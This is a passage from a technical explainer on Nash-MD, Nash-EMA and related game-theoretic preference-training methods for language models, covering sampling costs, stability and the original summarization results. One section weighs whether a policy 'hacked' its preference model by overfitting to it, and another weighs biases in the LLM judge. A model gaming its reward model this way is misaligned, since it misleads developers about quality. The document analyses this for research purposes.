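Generating from the token-level mixture takes two forward passes per token, one through each model. Nash-MD-PG already needs the reference policy for its KL penalty, but the reference can score all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Sampling the opponent's response from the mixture requires running the reference again after every token. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) both report that combining two models this way doubles decoding time and memory. The extra time and memory are needed only during training, because the developer deploys only the trained policy.

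In practice, token-level mixing can take much more than twice as long as normal generation. Chan and colleagues timed the generation of short structured documents with two prompts for the same model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 0.33 seconds per document by itself and 1.93 seconds with token-level mixing, about six times as long. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters took 0.27 and 2.19 seconds, a slowdown of about eight times. Their setup used separate GPUs to run the language models and combine the predictions, so the figures include overhead that a better implementation might avoid.

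Tiapkin and colleagues considered Nash-MD as a baseline for training a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, but left it out because the available implementation was too slow. They estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, and named sampling from the geometric mixture as the main bottleneck. They gave the same estimate for EGPO, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, but attributed it to its reference code repeatedly moving the optimizer's data in and out of memory. The estimate is rough and applies to particular programs, so it isn't a measured property of Nash-MD. Still, the comparison lacks results for Nash-MD, which was an obvious candidate.

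### Importance weighting

Weighting can correct for the difference between the two mixtures. Several responses are drawn from m̃, and each is given the weight w(y), the product of its normalizers. Responses on which the models disagreed get small weights. In the two-token example, responses starting with a get a weight of 0.6 and the others a weight of 1. The weighted share of responses starting with a is then 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, which is the correct value. The sampler has already run both models, so computing the weights requires no further passes.

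To use this in Nash-MD, a developer could compare the policy's response y with several opponent responses and take the weighted average of the preferences. The average is slightly biased with a finite number of opponent responses. With only one, the weighting has no effect, because a single weight divided by itself is 1.

Nash-MD-PG draws only one opponent response y' per prompt, but its gradient estimate can still be corrected by multiplying all of it, including the KL penalty, by the raw weight w(y'). Since w(y') averages Z under the token-level mixture, the result is on average Z times the exact Nash-MD-PG direction for that prompt. Only the size of the average update changes, and it is smaller on prompts where the models disagree more.

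Importance weighting works badly when a few responses carry most of the weight. Chan and colleagues cite a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. In the two-token example, this divergence, KL(m, m̃), is 0.032. A response made of 100 independent copies of the example would have a divergence of 3.2 and need roughly exp(3.2), or 24, samples. With 1,000 copies, it would need about 5 × 10^13 samples.

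### Rejection sampling

Because w(y) is never more than 1, the sampler can also use it as an acceptance probability. It generates a response from m̃, keeps it with probability w(y), and otherwise starts again. The accepted responses follow the mixture exactly, and the developer doesn't need to know Z. In the two-token example, the sampler would keep 60% of the responses that start with a and all of those that start with b. It can also apply the test at every token, continuing with probability z(h), to stop many of the rejected responses early.

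Rejection sampling takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is at most exp(β KL(π, μ)). At a divergence of 10, this bound is about 3.5 attempts for β = 0.125 and 148 for β = 0.5, the default in Hugging Face's trainer. The regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.008 can diverge from μ by as much as 62.5, which raises the bound to about 2,500 attempts even for β = 0.125. Rejection sampling therefore looks practical when the mixture weight is small and the policy stays fairly close to the reference, but it could quickly become too slow otherwise.

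### Sequential Monte Carlo

Both methods use a response's weight only after the response is complete, so they may generate a long response that ends up with almost no weight. Sequential Monte Carlo shifts computation to better candidates during generation. Chan and colleagues use it to sample from several kinds of mixture, including the geometric mixture. When the models share a vocabulary, the procedure for the geometric mixture works as follows.

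The sampler writes M partial responses, called particles, in parallel. It extends each by one token from the token-level mixture and multiplies its weight by z(h). When the weights become too uneven, it draws a new set of M particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, copying promising responses and dropping poor ones. It then gives them equal weight and continues. As M grows, the weighted particles approach the exact mixture. With one particle, the method reduces to ordinary token-level mixing. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies the same idea to power sampling with a single model.

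Chan and colleagues found that the sampler's accuracy improved with more particles but levelled off at around 10 to 25. Most of the benefit at ten particles appeared to come from the weights, because changing how often the sampler redrew its particles made almost no difference. The table gives the average time per document.

| Method | Llama, seconds | Qwen, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.33 | 0.27 |
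| Token-level mixture | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| 25 particles | 8.62 | 9.14 |
| 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Sampling with ten particles thus takes a little over twice as much computation as uncorrected mixing. Text quality improved modestly in the clearest comparison available, a word-sorting task with Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The equal-weight geometric mixture put 26.2% of its probability on correct answers with token-level mixing and 28.5% with ten particles, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Across tasks, better approximations of the geometric mixture mostly came with higher accuracy.

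These experiments combined finished models on tasks with a right answer. In Nash-MD, the sampler would supply an opponent for thousands of training steps, and a better opponent would help only indirectly, through comparisons between its responses and those of the policy being trained. A developer who already finds that mixture sampling takes too much compute may not want to double that compute for an indirect benefit.

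### Training a model to do the sampling

Another option is to train a network whose ordinary token-by-token output follows the geometric mixture. Its next-token probabilities would have to include the factor F, so the network would learn to predict later disagreement. Once trained, it would need only one forward pass per token.

Alami and colleagues tried training a model to sample from a geometric mixture in α-SPIN, a related self-play method. In α-SPIN, a model learns to prefer human-written answers to answers generated by its earlier versions, with a geometric mixture of its previous version and the original model as the reference. To generate answers from the same mixture, they fine-tuned the previous version as a generative flow network, a type of model that learns to produce outputs in proportion to a given score. The score was the mixture's numerator, which is easy to compute for a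 complete response.

At each iteration, Alami and colleagues trained the sampler for ten epochs on 1,000 prompts. The model's benchmark performance fell from iteration 1 onward. They concluded that the sampler needed more careful tuning to be accurate, so the result doesn't show that sampling from the exact mixture is harmful. It does illustrate a practical difficulty, which is that the sampler needs retraining throughout the run because the mixture changes whenever the policy does. In Nash-MD-PG, the policy changes at every step.

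This is the closest published attempt to use a corrected geometric mixture in preference training. Nobody appears to have tried importance weighting, rejection sampling or sequential Monte Carlo with Nash-MD itself. Some developers have instead stopped mixing the models' predictions. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adapts Nash-MD to train models against each other. Because vLLM, a widely used program for fast text generation, did not support token-level geometric mixtures, the paper uses the other opponent that Munos and colleagues proposed, a single network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

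## What is Nash-EMA?

Nash-EMA-PG is the second training method that Munos and colleagues proposed for language models. It uses the same policy-gradient step and KL penalty toward μ as Nash-MD-PG, but the policy plays against a single network whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past parameters.

Nash-EMA approximates fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played. Instead of storing every old policy, it keeps a moving average in one extra network, however long training lasts. A developer will usually have to store that network at four bytes per parameter, or 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, because two-byte formats round away the tiny updates that a slow average makes.

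Nash-EMA-PG needs more memory than Nash-MD-PG because it stores the averaged network in addition to the policy and μ. It needs less computation because its opponent, the averaged network, is an ordinary language model and doesn't require the slow token-by-token mixing of two models.

### The moving average

Let θ_t be the policy's parameters after t steps. The opponent's parameters are

θ̄_t = β θ̄_{t−1} + (1 − β) θ_t, with θ̄_0 = θ_0.

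Here β is the weight on the previous average, not an exponent on μ as in Nash-MD.

The paper prints this formula as θ̄_t = (1 − β)θ_t + βθ_0, with the initial parameters in place of the previous average. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the accompanying text describes a recursive average of past parameters, while the printed formula averages only the current and initial parameters. The experiments also rule out the printed formula. With β = 0.999, it would leave the averaged network almost identical to the initial model, yet that network beat the initial model in 97.7% of comparisons. The recursion above is the standard one, which Zhang and Ba (2026) also use in *EMA Policy Gradient*.

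Applying the recursion repeatedly gives

θ̄_t = (1 − β)(θ_t + βθ_{t−1} + β²θ_{t−2} + … + β^(t−1)θ_1) + β^t θ_0.

The weights shrink by a factor of β with each step back, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. With β = 0.999, about 63% of the total weight falls on the last 1,000 steps, and the average age of the parameters is 999 steps. Munos and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps and tried the three values of β in this table, along with the two extremes.

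| β | Approximate window, in steps | Weight on θ_0 after 1,000 steps | Weight on θ_0 after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 90% | 37% |

The opponent in Nash-EMA starts as the reference policy μ and gradually moves away from it. In Nash-MD-PG, μ keeps the same weight in the mixture throughout training.

Nash-EMA-PG matches Nash-MD-PG at the extremes of β. At β = 0 the average is the current policy, which gives self-play, and at β = 1 the average stays at the initial model, which gives a fixed opponent. Intermediate values aren't comparable, because β = 0.5 is halfway between self-play and a fixed opponent in Nash-MD-PG, while in Nash-EMA-PG it averages over about the last two steps, which is practically self-play.

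Fictitious play weights all past policies equally, which corresponds to raising β over time as 1 − 1/t. Nash-EMA keeps β constant, so the weight on old policies shrinks over time. It also takes one gradient step instead of finding a full best response, and averages parameters rather than policies.

### Why averaging parameters is not averaging policies

The simplest neural policy is a softmax with one adjustable logit per response. If two training checkpoints of this policy favor different responses, averaging their probabilities gives a different result from averaging their logits.

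| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Second checkpoint | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| Average of the logits | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |

Averaging logits averages log-probabilities, up to a constant, so the result is the normalized geometric mean of the two policies. The probability of y3 is 10% under both checkpoints but 15% under their geometric mean. In the three-rater cycle, y1's win rate is 11.7 percentage points higher than y2's against the true average, and 9.2 points higher against the geometric mean. A policy training against the geometric mean would therefore receive a somewhat different signal.

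For this kind of policy, the formula printed in the paper would give exactly Nash-MD's geometric mixture of π_t and μ. The correct recursion gives a geometric mean of all past policies that weights recent ones more heavily.

A network with more than one layer lacks even this property. For example, suppose a toy network has two parameters, a and b, and the logit of y1 minus the logit of y2 is the product ab. The parameters (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a difference of 4, so both networks choose y1 98% of the time. Although the two policies are identical, averaging their parameters gives (0, 0), which chooses y1 half the time.

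Checkpoints from a single training run are usually much closer together than this. In the toy network, the logit difference at the averaged parameters differs from the average logit difference by

(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4.

Halving the distance between the checkpoints therefore cuts the error to a quarter. The same holds for smooth networks in general, and the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means shrinks in the same way. Munos and colleagues concede that the averaged network may not equal the mixture of the past policies, but suggest that it could be a reasonable first-order approximation. As the toy calculation shows, this requires that the policy not change much within the averaging window.

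They support the suggestion with earlier work on weight averaging. The most relevant paper, *Model soups* (2022), averages the parameters of several fine-tuned models. Its analysis compares the averaged network with an ensemble that runs two models and averages their logits. One term in the difference between their losses always favors the ensemble, but it is small if the two models are similar or the averaged network makes confident predictions.

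This only partly supports Nash-EMA. An ensemble that averages logits computes a geometric mean, but fictitious play needs an arithmetic mean. Two models can also have nearly the same loss but different output distributions, and in a game the opponent's exact probabilities matter. Munos and colleagues also cite work that uses moving averages for other purposes. Grill and others (2020) used one to supply stable targets for self-supervised learning, which does not require the averaged network to reproduce a mixture.

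Zhang and Ba point to linear mode connectivity as a partial explanation of why moving averages work. The loss often stays low along the straight line in parameter space between networks that started from the same parameters. This is a good reason to expect the averaged model to perform well, but it doesn't show that the model behaves like a mixture of the earlier models.

### Does a lagging opponent help training converge?

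Munos and colleagues do not prove that Nash-EMA converges. Their convergence theorem for Nash-MD depends on the geometric mixture with μ, and the classical results on fictitious play assume full best responses to the true average of past policies.

If training converges, Nash-EMA can avoid the bias of Nash-MD-PG. Once the parameters stop changing, their average converges to the same values, so the policy is playing against itself. If the policy is tabular and gives every response a positive probability, it is then at π*.

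But the lag can also prevent training from settling. Take the three-rater cycle with a uniform reference policy, so that π* is uniform too. Let x_t be the current policy's small deviation from equilibrium in log-probabilities, and let x̄_t be its moving average. To first order, each update with step size η is

x_{t+1} = x_t + η(0.096 J x̄_t − τ x_t),

where J turns a deviation by 90 degrees within the plane of possible deviations. In self-play, x̄_t is simply x_t. The preferences then push the policy sideways, around the equilibrium, while the KL penalty pulls it inward. If the opponent lags behind, the push is at right angles to where the policy used to be, so part of it points outward. The policy is exploiting habits that it has already begun to abandon.

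With τ = 0.008 and η = 0.1, a small deviation shrinks by about 0.075% per step in self-play. Against a moving average with β = 0.999, it grows by about 0.13% per step, or roughly a factor of e every 770 steps. If the steps are small and τ is above about 0.048, the regularization is strong enough that deviations shrink for every β below 1. Deviations also shrink when the average is extremely slow, because the policy then has time to approach its best reply before the opponent changes, much as in fictitious play.

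The calculation shows that a moving-average opponent can make a convergent method diverge. The optimistic methods described earlier do the opposite, by predicting where the opponent will go next. The calculation doesn't show that Nash-EMA cycled in the original experiments, because the preferences in this example are purely cyclic, and the lag is harmless when preferences are differences of scores.

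### Returning the last policy or the average

A Nash-EMA run produces two usable models, the last policy θ_T and the averaged policy θ̄_T. Munos and colleagues evaluated both and marked the averaged versions with an asterisk in their tables. If training has settled, the two are the same. If the policy is still improving steadily, the average lags about 1,000 steps behind with β = 0.999 (10% of the run) and 2,000 with β = 0.9995 (20%). If the policy is circling or fluctuating, the average may be closer to the center and therefore better.

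In the original experiment, the averaged policy beat the last one in 65.9% of comparisons with β = 0.9995. With β = 0.999, it won only 48.0%, which is within the margin of error of a tie.

Small games offer a cleaner test because a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) trained networks by self-play on versions of rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the card game Goofspiel, with a KL penalty toward a moving average of the network's parameters. Across 24 random seeds per method, the averaged network ended with the lowest exploitability in eight of the nine games, ahead of the last policy and two methods that regularize toward uniform play. In the ninth, plain rock-paper-scissors, all the methods finished about level. In a harder version of that game, the last policy kept cycling near the equilibrium, which is where averaging should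 help most.

These results support evaluating the averaged policy but not using it as an opponent, since Maidment and colleagues used it only as the target of a penalty.

### The moving average as an anchor

Nash Prox, the algorithm of Tiapkin and colleagues, also gives the moving average this other role. Both responses in each comparison come from the current policy, as in self-play. The average appears in a second KL penalty, added to the usual one toward μ:

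τ KL(π, μ) + σ KL(π, π_θ̄),

where σ is the weight of the second penalty. By the identity for geometric mixtures, the two penalties together equal a single penalty, of weight τ + σ, toward a geometric mixture of μ and the averaged policy. The mixture that serves as the opponent in Nash-MD thus serves here as an anchor.

The method approximates a proximal point scheme, which repeatedly solves the game with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous solution. Replacing the previous solution with a moving average removes the need to decide when each subproblem is finished. If the average moves a fraction κ = 1 − β toward the policy at each step, about 1/κ gradient steps correspond to one subproblem. Tiapkin and colleagues found it helpful to reduce κ during training as 1/(ct + 1), for a constant c. With c = 1, this gives every past set of parameters equal weight, as fictitious play does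 for policies. In a synthetic test they used c = 0.3, which gives recent parameters more weight.

The average affects stability differently when it is used as an anchor. In the three-rater cycle, the second penalty pulls the current policy toward its recent past, which damps the rotation. The table shows how much a small deviation from equilibrium changes per step, with τ = 0.008, β = 0.999 and, for the anchor, σ = 10τ, the ratio used in the same synthetic test.

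| Use of the moving average | Step size 0.1 | Step size 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-play) | shrinks 0.08% | grows 7.4% |
| Opponent, as in Nash-EMA | grows 0.13% | grows 0.18% |
| Anchor, as in Nash Prox | shrinks 0.06% | shrinks 0.06% |

The anchor stabilizes self-play when large steps would make it overshoot, but slows it slightly when steps are small and self-play is already stable. The moving-average opponent is unstable at both step sizes.

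An anchor does not make every step size safe. Zhang and Ba, who use a moving average as the KL anchor when training language models on rewards, derive a limit for the case in which the gradient changes slowly. The gap between the policy and its average stays stable only if

α σ λ_max < 1 + β,

where α is the learning rate and λ_max measures how strongly the output distribution responds to the most sensitive change in the parameters. Above β, the gap already oscillates from step to step. Within these limits the anchor can be useful even without an opponent: it improved the results of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks.

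## What did the original summarization experiment find?

In 2023 Munos and colleagues tested their neural algorithms on a summarization task. Nash-MD-PG with a mixture weight of β = 0.125 beat every other model in the comparison, including one trained with RLHF, when a larger language model judged the summaries. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say it does not show that any method is superior.

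### The setup

The human data came from OpenAI, whose raters had compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Munos and colleagues trained preference models on 92,820 of these comparisons, using Google's T5X language models in three sizes. Larger models agreed with the raters more often on high-confidence comparisons, but going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters helped little, so the team used the 3-billion-parameter model. Its agreement rate peaked at about 78%, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size trained on the same data.

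The policies were smaller T5X models with 770 million parameters. All of them started from the same supervised fine-tuned model, which was also the reference policy μ, and trained for 10,000 steps. The researchers chose τ = 0.05 for the RLHF baseline after trying five regularization strengths, and τ = 0.008 for the Nash methods after trying four. These values are on different scales, because the KL penalty is weighed against a reward in RLHF and against a probability in the Nash methods. Between evenly matched responses, a small difference in Bradley-Terry reward changes the preference by about a quarter as much, so 0.05 for RLHF corresponds to roughly 0.0125 for the Nash methods, which is somewhat stronger regularization than the 0.008 they used.

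The main variable was β. The researchers tried nine evenly spaced values for Nash-MD-PG, from 0 (self-play) to 1 (the best reply to μ), and published results for all except 0.875. They published results for Nash-EMA-PG with β = 0.999 and 0.9995.

The researchers then used PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model, to judge every pairing of the 14 resulting models, prompting it to answer "1" or "2" to indicate the better summary. They estimated each win rate from 2,000 samples, with a 95% margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. They also compared the models using the preference model from training, with 1,000 comparisons per pair and a margin of at most 3.2 points.

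The evaluation prompts were probably not Reddit posts. Calandriello and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, took their prompts from XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles, and say the original experiment did the same. If so, the preference model was trained on summaries of a different kind of text from the one used to test the policies.

### The win rates

| Policy | Against RLHF, judged by PaLM 2 | Against RLHF, judged by the training preference model | Against μ, judged by the training preference model |
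|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (β = 0) | 48.9% | 74.1% | 98.1% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% | 98.6% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% | 98.3% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.5 | 50.1% | 66.1% | 97.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.0% | 97.0% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 28.4% | 34.0% | 96.7% |
| Best reply to μ (β = 1) | 14.8% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.999, last policy | 46.8% | 64.0% | 96.5% |
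| Nash-EMA, β = 0.999, averaged policy | 47.7% | 61.7% | 97.1% |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.9995, last policy | 32.0% | 53.1% | 97.0% |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.9995, averaged policy | 51.0% | 67.1% | 97.5% |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, Nash-MD with β = 0.125 won all 13 of its pairings by more than the margin of error. It beat self-play in 59.2% of comparisons, and its narrowest win was 53.0%, against the β = 0.375 version.

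The RLHF policy beat the reference policy in 99.0% of comparisons, as judged by PaLM 2, the highest rate for any model. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat the reference policy in 98.2%, yet it won the direct comparison with RLHF. Win rates this close to 100% are therefore a poor guide to which of two strong policies is better.

### How much does β matter?

Munos and colleagues conclude that mixture weights from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently outperform both self-play and the best reply to μ. Their results clearly support the claim about the best reply, but are less consistent against self-play. With PaLM 2 as the judge, β = 0.375 had a win rate of 54.5% against self-play, while β = 0.25 had 50.4%, which is within the margin of error. The result for β = 0.25 against RLHF is also within the margin of error.

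The win rate against RLHF also fluctuates as β rises from 0 to 0.5, going up, down, up and down again. The drop of 7.9 points between β = 0.125 and β = 0.25 is about five times the standard error expected from the number of comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling of summaries.

Differences between training runs are a better candidate. Two runs that differ only in random seed usually produce somewhat different policies, and Munos and colleagues report only one run per setting. Calandriello and colleagues later trained each of their methods with three seeds on the same task. The standard deviation of Nash-MD-PG's win rates across pairs of runs was between 2.0 and 4.1 points, depending on the opponent. If each result in the original experiment had a standard deviation of about 3 points, a 7.9-point gap between two results would be slightly less than two standard deviations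 of the difference. The advantage of β = 0.125 over self-play, 9.2 points above an even score, would be about three standard deviations. That would be fairly strong evidence if this were the only comparison, but it is weaker because β = 0.125 was the best of several values.

Results vary more smoothly with β under the training preference model. Policies from β = 0 to β = 0.375 do about equally well against RLHF, and performance falls steeply at higher values. In direct comparisons with self-play, β = 0.125 won 54.7% of the time, β = 0.25 won 50.6% and β = 0.375 won 50.9%. Large mixture weights therefore do worse under both judges. Both also rank β = 0.125 first, although its lead over its nearest rivals under the training preference model is smaller than the margin of error.

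The benefit of a small mixture weight may also depend on the other hyperparameters. Munos and colleagues used the same ones for all the Nash methods and did not try to optimize them. Calandriello and colleagues found no benefit from sampling from the mixture after tuning each of their regression methods, but mixing usually helped when the learning rate was lower than the best one. The mixture may compensate for imperfect hyperparameters, but testing this would require tuning self-play and Nash-MD-PG separately and repeating both with several seeds.

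### Did the best reply hack the preference model?

The policy trained against μ did badly against everything except μ. Munos and colleagues suggest that this may be "preference hacking", in which the policy overfits to its particular opponent and so adapts too closely to the preference model. In support, they cite a modest 94% win rate against self-play, but their table lists 94% as the win rate against μ and only 21.1% as the win rate against self-play.

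The policy trained to beat μ did better when PaLM 2 was the judge than when the preference model was. Its win rate rose slightly against μ, from 93.3% to 94.3%, and from 8.2% to 21.1% against self-play. The 93.3% was also the lowest win rate against μ of any trained policy under the preference model. These results are the opposite of what hacking the preference model should produce, which is a very high win rate against μ under that model and a lower one under an outside judge.

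A simpler explanation is that μ became too easy to beat. Suppose one summary beats those of μ 95% of the time and a better one beats them 98% of the time. A policy training against μ gains only 3 percentage points by switching to the better summary. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the better summary would win about 72% of the time against an opponent as good as the first, so the same switch would gain 22 points against that opponent. The KL penalty has the same weight in both cases, so it restrains the policy training against μ much more, and a value of τ that suits self-play may be far too high for β = 1. The same effect would explain the gradual decline between β = 0.5 and β = 0.75.

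The best reply's low score might even be correct for the regularized game. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat μ 5.3 percentage points more often than the best reply did, but at τ = 0.008 the best reply would still have the higher payoff if its KL divergence from μ were lower than Nash-MD's by more than 0.053/0.008, or about 6.6. Munos and colleagues do not report the divergences. They label the results from the training preference model as regularized preferences, which would already include the KL penalty, yet they calculate the error margins as for plain win rates. If the figures do include the penalty, the best-reply policy failed to maximize its own objective, and the likely remedy is more training or a different learning rate.

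Overfitting to the preference model is easier to suspect in self-play, whose win rate against RLHF fell from 74.1% when judged by the training preference model to 48.9% when judged by PaLM 2, the largest drop of any policy. Some drop was to be expected, because the Nash policies were trained using the first judge and the RLHF policy was trained using a separate reward model. But the drop was only 17.1 points for β = 0.125, compared with 25.2 for self-play, so a small mixture weight may limit overfitting by keeping the opponent closer to text on which the preference model is reliable. This is at most a hint, because the pattern is uneven, with a drop of 23.3 points for β = 0.25.

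### Nash-EMA

Three of the four Nash-EMA models lost to RLHF and to Nash-MD with β up to 0.5, though Munos and colleagues write that all four did. The exception, the averaged policy with β = 0.9995, won 51.0% of comparisons with RLHF, 49.6% with Nash-MD at β = 0.25 and 50.3% at β = 0.5, all ties. It lost to Nash-MD at β = 0.125 and β = 0.375.

They suggest that a network with averaged parameters may be a poor substitute for a true mixture of past policies. Another possible cause is that a slow average stays close to μ, and therefore weak, for much of a short run. Neither explains why the averaged policy clearly beat the last one at β = 0.9995. That win suggests that the policy was fluctuating or had deteriorated by the end of the run. The last policy's 32.0% against RLHF may therefore reflect where the run stopped more than the method itself.

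### How reliable was the judge?

PaLM 2 Large, rather than human raters, compared the trained models. Munos and colleagues call it a proxy for human raters and take the approach from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which measured how well the same model predicts human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. With a simple prompt and no examples, it agreed with raters on 76.1% of high-confidence comparisons. The preference model used in training was no less accurate, at about 78%, so the advantage of PaLM 2 as a judge is that the policies had not trained on its preferences.

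Random mistakes by the judge would mostly pull win rates toward 50% and hide real differences. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can create false differences. Lee and colleagues found that in 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position after they swapped the two summaries, and in 94% of those cases it chose the summary that came first. If one policy's summaries always came first, this bias would make it win about 58% of comparisons against an equally good policy. That 8-point lead is nearly as large as the one β = 0.125 had over RLHF.

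Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by judging each pair in both orders and averaging. Munos and colleagues do not mention doing this. A fixed order probably doesn't explain why β = 0.125 beat all 13 other models, unless its summaries always came first. It could matter more for the narrower results, such as the 56.1% for β = 0.375 against RLHF.

Length is another possible source of bias. Lee and colleagues found that their policies wrote longer summaries after reinforcement learning, and warned that this could influence even human raters. Human raters preferred their RLHF policy to its supervised starting point 73% of the time, and the policy still won after they controlled for length. That 73% is far below the 99.0% that PaLM 2 gave the RLHF policy in the Nash-MD experiment. The two experiments used different models and probably different kinds of text, so the figures are not directly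 comparable. But without human ratings or a correction for length, the 99.0% is not a reliable estimate of the share of people who would prefer the trained model.

### Is Nash-MD better than RLHF?

Even with a perfect judge, the experiment could not show whether searching for an equilibrium is better than maximizing a reward, because the two approaches learned from different feedback models and the preference model was slightly more accurate. Munos and colleagues say a full comparison would have to account for the quality of these models. Self-play, whose fixed point is the regularized equilibrium, only tied with RLHF.

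Tuning also has a large effect. Calandriello and colleagues obtained a 72.9% win rate for Nash-MD-PG against their own RLHF baseline, again with β = 0.125 and τ = 0.008. But their selection procedure favored Nash-MD-PG, because they chose its settings by its performance against that baseline, from runs of up to 30,000 steps, while they chose the baseline after 10,000 steps.

A preference model's main advantage, its ability to represent cycles, may also have mattered little on this task. All the differences between policies that exceed the margin of error fit a single ranking, whichever model is the judge. The only cycles are among near-ties. For example, the averaged Nash-EMA policy with β = 0.9995 narrowly beat RLHF, which narrowly beat self-play, which narrowly beat the averaged policy. Cycles between individual summaries could still exist, because averaging over many prompts can hide them.

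Munos and colleagues did not measure how close any policy came to the equilibrium. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat the 13 other models, but none of them had been trained to exploit it. Measuring its exploitability would require training a new opponent against it and subtracting the KL penalties. After those penalties, no policy can score more than one half against the regularized equilibrium, and β = 0.125 scored 54.7% against self-play on the training preference model. If that figure includes the penalties, self-play had not reached the equilibrium after 10,000 steps. If it is a plain win rate, self-play could still have reached it, but only if its KL divergence from μ was lower than that of β = 0.125 by at least 0.047/0.008, or about 5.9.

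## Do later algorithms do better than Nash-MD?

Several later algorithms do better in theory. With a constant step size, they approach the regularized equilibrium π* at a geometric rate, whereas Nash-MD settles a short distance from it. Their advantage is less clear with language models. In a direct test by Zhou and colleagues, replacing Nash-MD's policy gradient with a regression loss raised its win rate against the reference policy by about 18 percentage points, and switching to the best competing algorithm added fewer than 5 more.

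### Magnetic mirror descent, MPO and INPO

A faster method already existed when Munos and colleagues published Nash-MD. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, had introduced magnetic mirror descent 18 months earlier. They tested it on games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Applied to the preference game, the update is

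π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes P(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π, μ) − KL(π, π_t)/λ,

where λ is the step size. The reference policy μ is the "magnet" that attracts every update, and the last term keeps each step short. With a uniform magnet, the first penalty simply rewards randomness. *NashDreamer* (2026), a method for training agents to play hidden-information games, uses magnetic mirror descent in this form.

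For the preference game, this is again the OMD update, with step size η = λ/(1 + λτ). Sokota and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence.

They also prove that each update multiplies KL(π*, π_t) by at most 1/(1 + λτ), provided that λ ≤ τ/L². L limits how fast win rates can change as the opponent changes. If an opponent moves a share s of its probability from some responses to others, no response's win rate against it changes by more than s. That move has size 2s in the theorem's measure of distance, so L = 1/2 and the condition becomes λ ≤ 4τ. Rewritten for OMD, this allows any η up to 4τ/(1 + 4τ²) and gives a factor of 1 − ητ per update. Nan and colleagues published the same condition and rate for OMD in 2026.

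Wang and colleagues adapted the update to language models as Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO). They estimate the win rate from sampled responses and put both KL terms directly into the training objective, so they don't need to generate text from a mixture. They also replace the magnet with the current policy from time to time to reach the equilibrium of the original game. Their implementation departs from the theorem by changing the opponent only when the magnet changes, so between replacements the policy trains against a fixed opponent instead of its current version.

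In a safety test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the MPO model after three rounds won 79.5% of comparisons against its supervised starting point and lost 9.6%, as judged by GPT-4o. A version trained without self-play on the same number of prompts won 30.1% and lost 15.7%, and the rest were ties. This agrees with the original summarization experiment, where the policy trained only against μ did worst. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that a policy trained on general preferences can overfit to a fixed opponent.

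*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) turns the OMD update into a regression problem. In each round the current policy writes pairs of responses, and a judge picks a winner w and a loser l. Training then minimizes the average of

(log(π(w)/m_t(w)) − log(π(l)/m_t(l)) − η/2)²,

where m_t is the same geometric mixture as in Nash-MD. The mixture's normalizing factor cancels between the two logarithms, so a developer only has to run π_t and μ over finished responses. INPO thus uses the exact mixture over complete responses as an anchor and avoids the slow, approximate sampling that Nash-MD needs for its opponent.

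INPO's published guarantee looks weaker than Nash-MD's. With shrinking steps, the last policy satisfies

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)),

where C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, and B is an assumed limit on how far any log-probability moves from μ's. For exact updates that start at μ, the discounted-sum argument gives B ≤ 1/τ and therefore C = 1. The bound is then four times the original one for Nash-MD. But because INPO's exact update is also magnetic mirror descent, the geometric rate applies to it as well, with a suitable constant step.

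The INPO experiments started from a supervised Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and ran for three rounds. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and the win rate is corrected for length. INPO's win rate was 42.6%, compared with 28.5% for iterative DPO with the same preference model and 32.8% for SPPO, a self-play method that estimates each response's average win rate. On the technical questions of Arena-Hard, INPO scored 37.8%, iterative DPO 29.6% and SPPO 29.2%.

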